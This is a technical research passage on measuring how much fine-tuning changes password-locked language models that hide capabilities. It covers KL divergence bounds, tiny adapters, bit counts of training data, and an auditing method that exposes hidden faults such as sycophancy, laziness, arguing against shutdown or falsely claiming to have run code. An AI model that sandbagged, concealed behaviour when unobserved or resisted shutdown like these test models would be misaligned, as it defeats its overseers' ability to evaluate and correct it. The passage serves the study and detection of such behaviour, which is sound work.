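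Many papers calculate the KL of best-of-n sampling as $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is only an upper limit. It is accurate when the model has so many possible answers that it rarely produces the same one twice, and when no two answers get the same score. Right-or-wrong grading is far from meeting the second condition because it gives only two scores. In the paper's simplest example, a model gives a right or a wrong answer with equal probability, and its true KL never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. Mroueh proves the same upper limit under weaker assumptions and finds it exact for certain continuous rewards.

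For the two locks on four-option questions, the formula overstates the change considerably:

| Locked success rate | $n$ | Success rate with best-of-n | Exact KL(new‖old) | $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 58% | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 25% | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.39 | 5.91 |
| 2% | 45 | 60% | 1.67 | 2.83 |
| 2% | 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.91 | 5.91 |

An experimenter can also keep sampling until a correct answer appears. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. They show that its KL divergence from the original model is exactly $-\ln p_0$, where $p_0$ is the model's chance of success on one attempt, and that this is the smallest value possible for a method that always succeeds. Rewind-and-repeat takes $1/p_0$ attempts on average, or 50 for a model that succeeds 2% of the time.

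The number of attempts needed for a first success also gives an estimate of this minimum. If that number is $M$, the estimate is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{M-1}$, or zero if the first attempt succeeds. Beirami and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average. A single run can be far off, so an experimenter would average over many. For example, a first success on attempt 50 gives 4.48 nats, while one on attempt 10 gives 2.83. If the experimenter instead samples a fixed number of answers and none is correct, the estimated success rate is zero and the estimated minimum is infinite.

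## How large are the output changes that have been measured?

Nobody appears to have published a KL divergence or Fisher measurement for a run that unlocks a sandbagging model. The nearest figures come from fine-tuning ordinary small language models. Reinforcement learning changed each answer by roughly 0.4 to 71 nats, and supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers changed each one by roughly 9 to 1,250 nats (the units are inferred from the size of the numbers). These models had no lock, so the figures are only a loose guide to unlocking.

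### What the locking experiments report

Greenblatt and colleagues report the share of greedy answers that are correct, but give no KL or Fisher figure for an unlocking run in the main text or appendices. Hofstätter and colleagues likewise compare elicitation methods by how much hidden performance each recovers, and neither paper's scores can be converted into divergences.

This work does use KL as a training tool. *Password-locked models* used a small KL penalty to stabilise training. Greenblatt and colleagues set the corresponding coefficient in DPO to 0.1, and in the iterated version they replaced the reference model at the start of each round. The coefficient sets how strongly training resists change, but the model may still change a lot if the rewards outweigh the penalty.

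Greenblatt and colleagues describe one of their locks precisely enough to allow a rough estimate of the output change. To make a model write random tokens, they drew a score for every token in the vocabulary from a standard normal distribution and converted the scores into probabilities. They then trained the model to use those same probabilities at every position when the password was missing. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the average log-probability of a token under this distribution is $-\ln 100{,}000-0.5$, or about −12. A working program of 200 tokens then has a log-probability of about −2,400. If the unlocked model's entropy is 0.5 nats per token, KL(new‖old) is about 2,300 nats per program.

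The true figure could be much lower, because the locked model may have imitated the random distribution imperfectly and still favored sensible tokens. The estimate is still thousands of times larger than the change needed to unlock a model that guesses on multiple-choice questions. However, models with the random lock needed only slightly more demonstrations than the others, so needing few demonstrations is poor evidence that the output change was small.

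### The same accuracy with a smaller change

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison of output changes between training methods. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Supervised fine-tuning used solutions from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and answers from GPT-4o for chemistry. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0. They trained dozens of models with different settings, which let them compare runs with similar accuracy.

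Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy on the science questions with a smaller KL than supervised fine-tuning, even though the runs used no KL penalty. On all three tasks, reinforcement learning also left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the unrelated tests. Supervised fine-tuning on the science questions produced the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

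The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts this forgetting. A thorough search with language models would have taken too much compute, so they used a small three-layer image classifier. They first trained it on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Varying the learning rate, schedule and checkpoint gave about 500 results for each training method. The table shows how well a quadratic curve based on each quantity predicted the forgetting, where an $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

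| Quantity | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in weights, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Both KL directions did far better than any measure of the weights. The Fisher-weighted figure is one of the few empirical results for Fisher information in this area, but it is not a fair test of Fisher information as a measure of output change on the new task, because Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the matrix on inputs from the *old* task and because a quadratic formula with a fixed matrix becomes unreliable over a long training run.

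Another experiment tested whether the final distribution matters more than the training method. A network was fine-tuned on labels drawn from the distribution of correct labels closest to its original outputs, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. A network fine-tuned on labels produced by one that had already been through reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning.

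Demonstrations from GPT-4 and demonstrations in the locked model's own strong style could raise its score equally while changing its outputs by different amounts. Greenblatt and colleagues tried both kinds and found similar scores on every task except code critiques, but they didn't measure the change in outputs. The experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that demonstrations in the model's own style would change the outputs less.

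We can't tell from these results how large the change would be, because an $R^2$ has no units and Shenfeld and colleagues show the absolute KL values only in plots. It is also unclear how much of the improvement on the new tasks came from abilities the language model already had. With a password-locked model, the score with the password would at least be a known target.

### Absolute values from ordinary fine-tuning

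Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) report KL values in *Retaining by Doing*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three tasks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU with written reasoning, and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from either the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or the original model itself ("Self-SFT").

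The table shows KL(old‖new), estimated on 100 examples from each task's evaluation set. The figures in brackets are the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative figure means accuracy improved slightly.

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, another model's answers | 61.1 (26.2) | 48.4 (28.9) | 1,254.7 (24.2) |
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 52.4 (6.9) | 39.3 (34.6) | 796.7 (25.3) |
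| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 (1.6) | 4.1 (0.3) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, another model's answers | 47.8 (6.2) | 9.2 (11.9) | 846.6 (29.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0 (3.0) | 3.0 (14.0) | 896.1 (19.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

Chen and colleagues don't state whether these values are per token or per answer. The values are almost certainly totals for whole answers, because 1,254.7 per token would mean that the tuned model typically gives the original model's tokens a probability of around $e^{-1255}$. The Countdown values may be so large partly because the original models write long attempts at these puzzles, but we can't convert the totals into per-token figures without the answer lengths.

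Fine-tuning on another model's answers produced a KL 12 to 32 times as large as GRPO did. The runs were not matched for accuracy, and the supervised runs sometimes gained more on instruction following. The GRPO runs also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. When the researchers removed it, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same in most cases, but they don't report the KL for those runs. All the methods trained these small models at a learning rate of 0.0001, 20 times the rate for the study's seven- and eight-billion-parameter models. The higher rate may have made the changes unusually large.

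Self-SFT's KL was 7.5 to 26 times that of GRPO, even though Self-SFT trains the model only on its own correct answers. The direction of the measurement could explain part of the gap. KL(old‖new) grows without limit as the tuned model's probability of giving the original model's wrong answers approaches zero, even if its correct answers change little. Another likely cause is that Self-SFT collects the answers once, before training, whereas GRPO collects new ones as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues collected new answers at the start of every epoch, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting.

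At the other extreme, GRPO changed Qwen's MMLU answers by only 0.4. If the unit is nats, this is close to the theoretical minimum for a moderate rise in accuracy. Unlocking could therefore take a similarly small change if the lock is shallow and the model learns from its own answers.

Reinforcement learning may lose some of its advantage on a deeply locked model, whose locked answers are very far from its hidden ones. This assumes that the model produces some good answers to reward. Chen and colleagues also simulated training with simple one-dimensional distributions, in which one peak stood for old knowledge and another had to move to a new target. The simulated counterpart of reinforcement learning usually left the old peak alone, but began to disturb that peak as the target moved further away.

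### Forgetting as an indirect sign of change

The evidence is mixed on whether KL on the new task reliably determines how much a model forgets. If it did, an experimenter could use lost skills as a rough sign of how far unlocking had moved the outputs. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, the $R^2$ between KL and forgetting fell to 0.71, which they attribute to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks.

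The second figure combines tasks with very different KL scales. Calculated separately for each task from the table above, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and about 0.9 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation uses only six results and mostly reflects the gap between GRPO and the two supervised methods. In all four comparisons between the supervised methods on MMLU and Countdown, the run with the larger KL forgot *less*.

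In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) studied models that learn facts from documents. They compared the average KL per token on the training documents with how much worse the models became at following instructions and solving mathematics problems. One collection of documents, KUP, consists of 5,000 invented news articles that contradict the models' existing knowledge. The other, BioASQ, consists of 3,226 biomedical documents.

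| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations for BioASQ are negative, so more change went with less forgetting. But none of the eight correlations is significant at the usual 5% level, because each rests on only six results and would have to exceed about 0.81 in size. There was also less forgetting to explain on BioASQ. For example, ordinary fine-tuning left Llama's IFEval score unchanged at 85.25%.

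Padmanabhan and colleagues also used a different measurement from the earlier ones. They compared the models' next-token distributions on documents that neither model had written, rather than on the models' own answers. The result weakens the case for a general law, but it does not show that KL on a model's own answers fails to predict forgetting.

They also found, perhaps more relevantly for locks, that the models mostly lost skills that had improved between the base model and the finished one. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to return a model to its earlier behaviour. A password lock is also a late addition, so fine-tuning could loosen it in the same way. That would fit the finding that training on weak answers unlocks some models slightly, though nobody has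 tested this explanation on those models.

### Where in an answer the change occurs

The same total KL can be spread over every word of an answer or concentrated at a few decisions. Early evidence comes from comparing base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that developers have trained to be helpful and safe.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had the trained version of a model write an answer, then checked how highly the base version ranked each token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the chat version's token was the base model's first choice at about 78% of positions and among its top three at about 92%. The tokens that changed most were largely stylistic, such as those in linking phrases and safety warnings.

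A token's rank can stay the same while its probability changes substantially. If there are only two possible tokens and one rises from 0.5 to 0.99, it can remain the first choice even though the KL at that position is 0.64 nats. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the KL directly between base and safety-trained models along harmful answers, and found that it was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

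Reinforcement learning for reasoning also seems to depend on a minority of tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues measured how uncertain a model was at each position. The model was nearly certain about most tokens, and the few uncertain ones came where the reasoning could go in different directions. Reinforcement learning mainly adjusted the uncertainty at those points. Training on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them for an eight-billion-parameter model, and better for a larger one. Uncertainty differs from KL, though, because a model can switch its preference between two tokens without becoming more or less certain.

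The profile for a locked model could depend on the lock. If the opening tokens determine whether the answer is strong or weak, most of the change should come early, as in the safety comparison. If the locked model starts competently and then makes a mistake at a crucial step, the change should come later. If the demonstrations have a distinctive style, there may also be a small change at nearly every token, and in a long answer these small changes could add up to more than all the others.

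### How to measure the change in a locked model

A suitable model is public. A comment on *Stress testing capability elicitation by training*, a forum post about the 2024 experiments, gives the password and a link to the weights of a Deepseek mathematics model that imitates Pythia-1B when the password is absent. Its locking data came from the training split of MATH, so an experimenter could take separate sets of problems for unlocking and measurement from the test split.

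The experimenter would first sample several answers to each measurement problem, with and without the password, to estimate the success rates. They would then fine-tune the model on ordinary prompts and save many checkpoints. Four divergences between the three distributions would be useful:

| Divergence | Model that writes the answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| KL(password‖locked) | Locked model with the password | How much the lock conceals |
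| KL(tuned‖locked) | Tuned model | The unlocking change, for comparison with the theoretical minimum |
| KL(locked‖tuned) | Locked model without the password | The same change in the direction that Shenfeld and Chen report |
| KL(tuned‖password) | Tuned model | How far the result differs from the hidden behaviour |

In each case, the model named first generates the answers at temperature 1, and both models then compute their full next-token distributions at every position. The prompt contains the password only when the password distribution is being calculated. Adding up the exact KL at each position reduces the noise, but the remaining noise still depends on the number of answers. If the totals for individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the mean over 100 independent answers has a standard error of 1 nat, which is too large to detect a 1-nat change reliably.

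The main result should come from measuring the output change on the same held-out problems used for the score. Repeating the measurement on unrelated prompts would show how far the change extends beyond those problems. For each set of prompts, the experimenter should report the total change per answer, the average change per token, the length of the answers, and how the change varies by token position. If the program cuts off long answers, it has to use the same limit for every model.

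Comparisons between training methods should use checkpoints with the same sampled accuracy. Otherwise a method can seem to need less output change only because it unlocked less of the ability. Greedy accuracy is worth reporting for comparison with earlier work, but it cannot replace sampled accuracy for matching checkpoints.

For example, suppose that unlocking raises the sampled success rate from 3% to 45% on every problem, and that KL(tuned‖locked) is 12 nats per 200-token answer, or 0.06 nats per token. The change in success rate accounts for 0.9 nats. The other 11.1 nats come from shifts in probability among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones, including shifts in style. To see how much of this the demonstrations cause, the experimenter could repeat the run using answers the locked model gives with the password as demonstrations, then compare the two runs' KL values at 45%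 success.

Someone who knows the password could also use context distillation as a comparison. Padmanabhan and colleagues use this method to teach a model the content of documents. A frozen copy of the model reads a passage with the preceding text, and the trained copy learns to match its predictions without that text. For a password-locked model, the frozen copy would see the password and the trained copy would not. This would restore the hidden behaviour without introducing another model's style, and would show how much the change affects responses to unrelated prompts.

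The saved checkpoints could also be used to measure Fisher length without building the Fisher matrix. The Fisher length of the step between two very close checkpoints is approximately $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Adding these lengths gives the length of training's path through the space of output distributions. Comparing this total with the divergence between the first and last models would show whether training moved fairly directly or made large changes that it later reversed.

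## How few parameters and how many bits of training data does unlocking take?

In language models without a password lock, training 10 to 100 parameters can recover up to half of what full fine-tuning adds, and a few bits of information from a single example are sometimes enough for large gains. There seem to be no comparable figures for password-locked models. Training with few parameters or bits may also still change a model's outputs a lot.

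### Ten to a hundred parameters

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and others trained only a random selection of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap in scores between the original pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

In a model with seven billion parameters, 100 parameters are one in 70 million. Ordinary LoRA trains far more. On Qwen2.5-7B, it trains about 2.5 million parameters at rank 1, its smallest setting, and 81 million at rank 32, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Ward, Riechers and Shai recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning with only a rank-1 adapter on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

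The 2025 experiments found that a logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. Because the numbers span several powers of ten, a natural way to write such a curve is

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{1}{1+(N_{50}/N)^{s}},$$

where $N$ is the number of trained parameters, $N_{50}$ is the number that recovers half the gap and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. As an illustration, suppose that 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%. Then $s$ is about 0.64, and the curve gives 19% for 10 parameters and 81% for 1,000. Performance rises smoothly on this curve, so there is no number of parameters at which the ability suddenly appears.

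The same pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. It also held when the models could use more computing power to answer.

These numbers are upper bounds on the minimum, because the researchers chose the parameters at random and a better selection might need fewer. Full fine-tuning may also have taught these ordinary models something new, so recovering the gap may not be purely unlocking.

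### One trained number can move many weights

A trained parameter doesn't have to be one of the model's own weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ and describe the directions in which $W$ acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share, so changing a single $v_i$ can shift weights throughout the network.

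Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. The model's accuracy was 76% before training. Training one parameter added about four points, training 13 raised accuracy to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. They also trained the model on harder math problems and tested it on six benchmarks. The last column is calculated from its average scores on those benchmarks.

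| Trained parameters | GSM8K (%) | Average of six tests (%) | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 49 | 91.5 | 49.6 | 62% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 92.2 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 | 100% |

The untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment but 88.2% in the second, which used another group's set-up and baseline figures. The 12-point gap suggests that the prompt or the required answer format greatly affects the score. Some of the 15-point gain from training 13 parameters may therefore come from learning to present answers correctly. In the second set-up, training 13 parameters added only 3.6 points on GSM8K, although it added much more on the harder tests.

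The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the model. Training sixteen parameters recovered only 29% of the full gain in the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and larger models generally needed fewer. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer than Llama models. They mention that other researchers suspect Qwen's original training included similar problems.

The small adapter also limits how much information training can store. Its thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, and the random matrices contain nothing about mathematics because they don't depend on the training data. The experimenters drew four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes and marked each answer right or wrong. These marks supplied up to 90,000 bits, nearly all of which were either redundant or lost.

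Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and Morris and colleagues report that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest this is because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to fit the wording and layout along with the mathematics. A reward depends only on whether the answer was right, and features that don't affect that average out over many attempts.

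If this is correct, the method that unlocks a model by changing the fewest parameters may not need the fewest examples. Greenblatt and colleagues often unlocked their models with one demonstration, but training could change all of the weights. Reinforcement learning might unlock a model with a tiny adapter, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeds. Qwen already solved most GSM8K problems before training, so it had many successes to learn from.

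Unlocking can work without changing any parameters. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) restored 94% to 101% of the hidden performance of eleven password-locked models by editing their internal activity. Hofstätter and colleagues had earlier found that activation steering failed on password-locked models. The edits did not work on circuit-broken models.

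### Detecting hidden behaviours with a fraction of the parameters

Limiting the number of trained parameters can also help an auditor compare models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already behaves that way in some hidden context.

They collect examples that blatantly show the suspected behaviour, without the context that triggers it. They then choose a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters and fine-tune only those, usually for 100 steps. Every few steps, another language model judges how strongly the model shows the behaviour on held-out prompts. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so they divide the final score by the score the same model reaches when all the trainable parameters can change:

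$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all of them}}.$$

The result means little without a control, which can be a similar model that lacks the behaviour or a different behaviour that the tested model is not known to hide.

Kane and colleagues first built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one hidden fault: sycophancy, leaving out risks, laziness, arguing against being shut down, or recommending tempting quick fixes. Each model showed its fault only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. Matching control models were trained on the same kinds of prompts but always answered well. Ten standard attacks, such as putting words at the start of the model's reply, brought out the faults about as often in the controls as in the models with hidden faults.

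The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on 450 examples of each fault. The models that already had the fault learned it faster than their controls. When the researchers trained 5% of each faulty model's parameters on all five sets of examples, four of the five models recovered nearly all of their own fault and much less of the others. The exception was the model with the laziness fault, which was hard for every model to learn with so few parameters.

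| Tested model | Hidden behaviour | Controls | Share of parameters that separated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-8B models | One of the five faults | Matching models without the fault | Most clearly 3–10%, but 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven AuditBench models | Various, such as inventing citations | Qwen3-14B | Most clearly 10–20% |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Apparent emotional distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 15–25% |
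| Gemma3-27b-it | Apparent emotional distress | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | Angry outbursts, recommending hard drugs | 5% and 10% |

AuditBench is a collection of models that other researchers had trained to hide behaviours and not to confess to them. Kane and colleagues tested seven of these models, using 200 examples of behaviour that was only related to the hidden one. For a model that hid a bias against AI regulation, for example, the examples dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. The method still separated all seven models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. But they had selected models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly, so the method might work less well on the rest.

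Nobody deliberately gave Gemma and Qwen3.6 their behaviours. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6 falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out or recommend drugs. At 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

The separation between the tested model and the control disappears if the experimenter trains too few parameters or all of them. Neither model learns anything when too few can change, and the examples are enough to teach either one the behaviour when all of them can. Suppose the tested model has a hidden behaviour and recovers half of it when 3% of its parameters can change, while the control needs 20%, and both follow a logistic curve with a steepness of 2. At 0.1%, both stay close to zero. At 8%, the tested model reaches 88% and the control 14%, and at 100% they reach almost 100% and 96%.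 Dividing by the score for full training removes the remaining difference at 100%, because $R$ is then 1 for every model by definition.

A "limited" share of parameters can still be a large number. For the larger models, $p$ is a share of the parameters in a LoRA adapter, and 5% of an adapter with 81 million parameters is about four million. That is about 40,000 times as many as the 100 parameters that recovered up to half the gap in the 2025 experiments. Gemma needed 15% to 25% in one comparison, but 5% was enough in the other, so an auditor can't apply a fixed cut-off and has to run controls each time. The experiments on the five Qwen3-8B faults took 993 training runs and 291 hours of GPU time.

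This method tests for behaviours, not capabilities. Any of these models can flatter a user or stop a task halfway, and the method tests how readily it does so. A control that lacked a difficult skill might be unable to learn it from 450 examples even if every parameter were trained, and the separation could then remain at 100%. Kane and colleagues did not test this on password-locked models. They also don't know how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or flags one that isn't there. An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it.

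### Counting the bits a model absorbs

The number of training examples is a crude measure of how much a model learns, because examples differ greatly in how much new information they give the model. Donoway and colleagues measure learning with excess description length (EDL), the number of bits of generalizable information a model absorbs from its training labels.

The loss on an example is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It is also the number of bits needed to encode that answer using the model's predictions. An answer with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs three. EDL adds up the losses during the first pass through the data, measuring each one just before the model trains on that example. It then subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

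$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before it trains on example $i$, $\theta^*$ is the finished model, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average loss on new examples.

The formula can be understood by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She uses the model's predictions to encode the first answer and sends it to Bob, and both train their copies on it before she encodes the next. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the first term of the formula is the total number of bits she sent. The second term is the part of that total that would still be needed for new answers, because the trained model can't predict them perfectly. The difference is what the model learned that carries over to new questions.

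For example, suppose a model starts by guessing on four-option questions and trains on four of them:

| Question | Probability of the correct letter before training on it | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The losses add up to 4.11 bits. If the finished model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.70 on new questions, its total loss on four of them is 2.06 bits, so EDL is about 2.1 bits. If a second model starts and finishes at the same level but needs 400 questions, with an average loss of 1.2 bits per question during the first pass, its EDL is about 274 bits.

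Later passes add nothing to the first term, but they can reduce the final test loss. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on one demonstration up to 1,024 times, the EDL would have been the model's starting loss on that demonstration minus its final test loss. They published accuracies but not losses, so we can't calculate the EDL from their results.

We can put a rough ceiling on EDL for the multiple-choice models that Niyigaba and colleagues unlocked with four answer letters. If training never makes the model worse on average, EDL can't exceed the number of examples times the total fall in test loss. If we treat the accuracy of their Mistral model on MMLU as the probability it gives the correct letter on every question, its loss falls by about 1.5 bits per letter, so the ceiling for four letters is about 6 bits.

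EDL depends on the training method as well as the model and the data. With a lower learning rate, the model improves more slowly, so more examples in the first pass have a high loss. EDL values from Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU runs would therefore not be directly comparable with those from their other tasks, which used a higher rate. The order of the examples also affects EDL. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variation between runs, especially with small datasets. Their theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply to TinyLoRA's results with reinforcement learning.

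### Random labels, competing rules, coverage and format

Donoway and colleagues use simple models of learning to explain what makes EDL large or small. In one, the labels are random. If there are four possible labels, each takes two bits to encode on the first pass, so 100 of them take 200 bits. A model can memorise them all in later passes, but a new random label still takes at least two bits, so the second term is also about 200 bits and EDL is zero. If memorising makes the model confidently wrong on new examples, EDL can be negative.

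In another of their examples, a model is undecided between several rules. Suppose it considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" label then rules out the other 1,023, which removes 10 bits of uncertainty, since $\log_2 1{,}024=10$. Donoway and colleagues say that a binary label like this adds at most one bit to EDL, even though it removes many bits of uncertainty about the rule.

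That limit doesn't hold for a surprising label. The model gave "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the loss on it is also 10 bits. If half the rules had predicted "yes", the loss would have been one bit, and the label would have ruled out only half of them. On average, a binary label can't give more than one bit of information about the rule.

The example still helps explain why eliciting a skill can take little training data. If a model already has eight skills it could use to respond to a prompt, three bits are enough to identify the right one, and a single demonstration can easily supply them. The model needs those bits only once, and they improve its predictions on every later prompt. But the same three bits can't teach the model one of these skills if it has none of them.

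Coverage matters when a task consists of many separate pieces. A rule that saves five bits per example, but applies to only 1% of prompts, reduces the average test loss by just 0.05 bits. Donoway and colleagues also consider a task with $K$ separate concepts, where each example teaches one concept chosen at random and knowing a concept saves $\Delta$ bits. After $n$ examples the expected EDL is approximately

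$$K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\tfrac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

The middle columns below show the resulting values for 100 concepts worth five bits each. The last column shows a task with a single five-bit concept, which the model learns from the first example.

| Examples | EDL, 100 concepts (bits) | EDL per example, 100 concepts | EDL per example, one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
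| 100 | 132 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| 179 | 267 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

When there are many concepts, EDL per example rises at first because the model can't predict new examples well until it has seen most of the concepts. It peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, then falls as examples begin to repeat what the model has learned. With one concept, it falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to rise and then fall when fine-tuning teaches an ability, and to fall from the start when fine-tuning elicits one.

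Learning an answer format can obscure this difference. If the demonstrations all begin "The answer is", a model that has been replying with a bare number quickly learns to add those words. EDL per example starts high and falls, which looks like eliciting, even if the model still has to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself. This is difficult when the answer is a program, because layout and variable names appear throughout.

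### Measurements in real models

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies EDL to language models of several families and sizes, testing them on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more information.

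In some of the experiments behind the theory, Donoway and colleagues used Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a one-billion-parameter model called TinyStories. As they added data, EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited an existing ability, but rose at first when training taught a new one. When they randomly shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to almost zero, as the theory predicts.

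In the most direct test, researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator signs. Training the model on a related task then looked like eliciting an ability, whereas before it had looked like teaching one, and it took 10 to 100 times less information. Because the researchers had added the skill themselves, they could attribute the difference to it.

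They also found that a small adapter starts to perform worse than full fine-tuning when EDL exceeds a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. That threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for eliciting and more than 1 bit for teaching. So eliciting needs more parameters per bit, even though it usually needs fewer in total. Suppose eliciting an ability takes 10 bits and teaching it takes 100,000. Eliciting it would then need an adapter with 1,000 parameters (at 0.01 bits per parameter), while teaching it would need one with 100,000 (at 1 bit per parameter).

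Limited storage can't easily explain the low threshold, because *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) puts the capacity of full fine-tuning at 3.95 bits per parameter, at least 40 times higher than the threshold. An adapter with few parameters may instead be unable to make the particular change that unlocks the ability, even if that change takes little information to describe. Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open.

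### A few bits can change every answer

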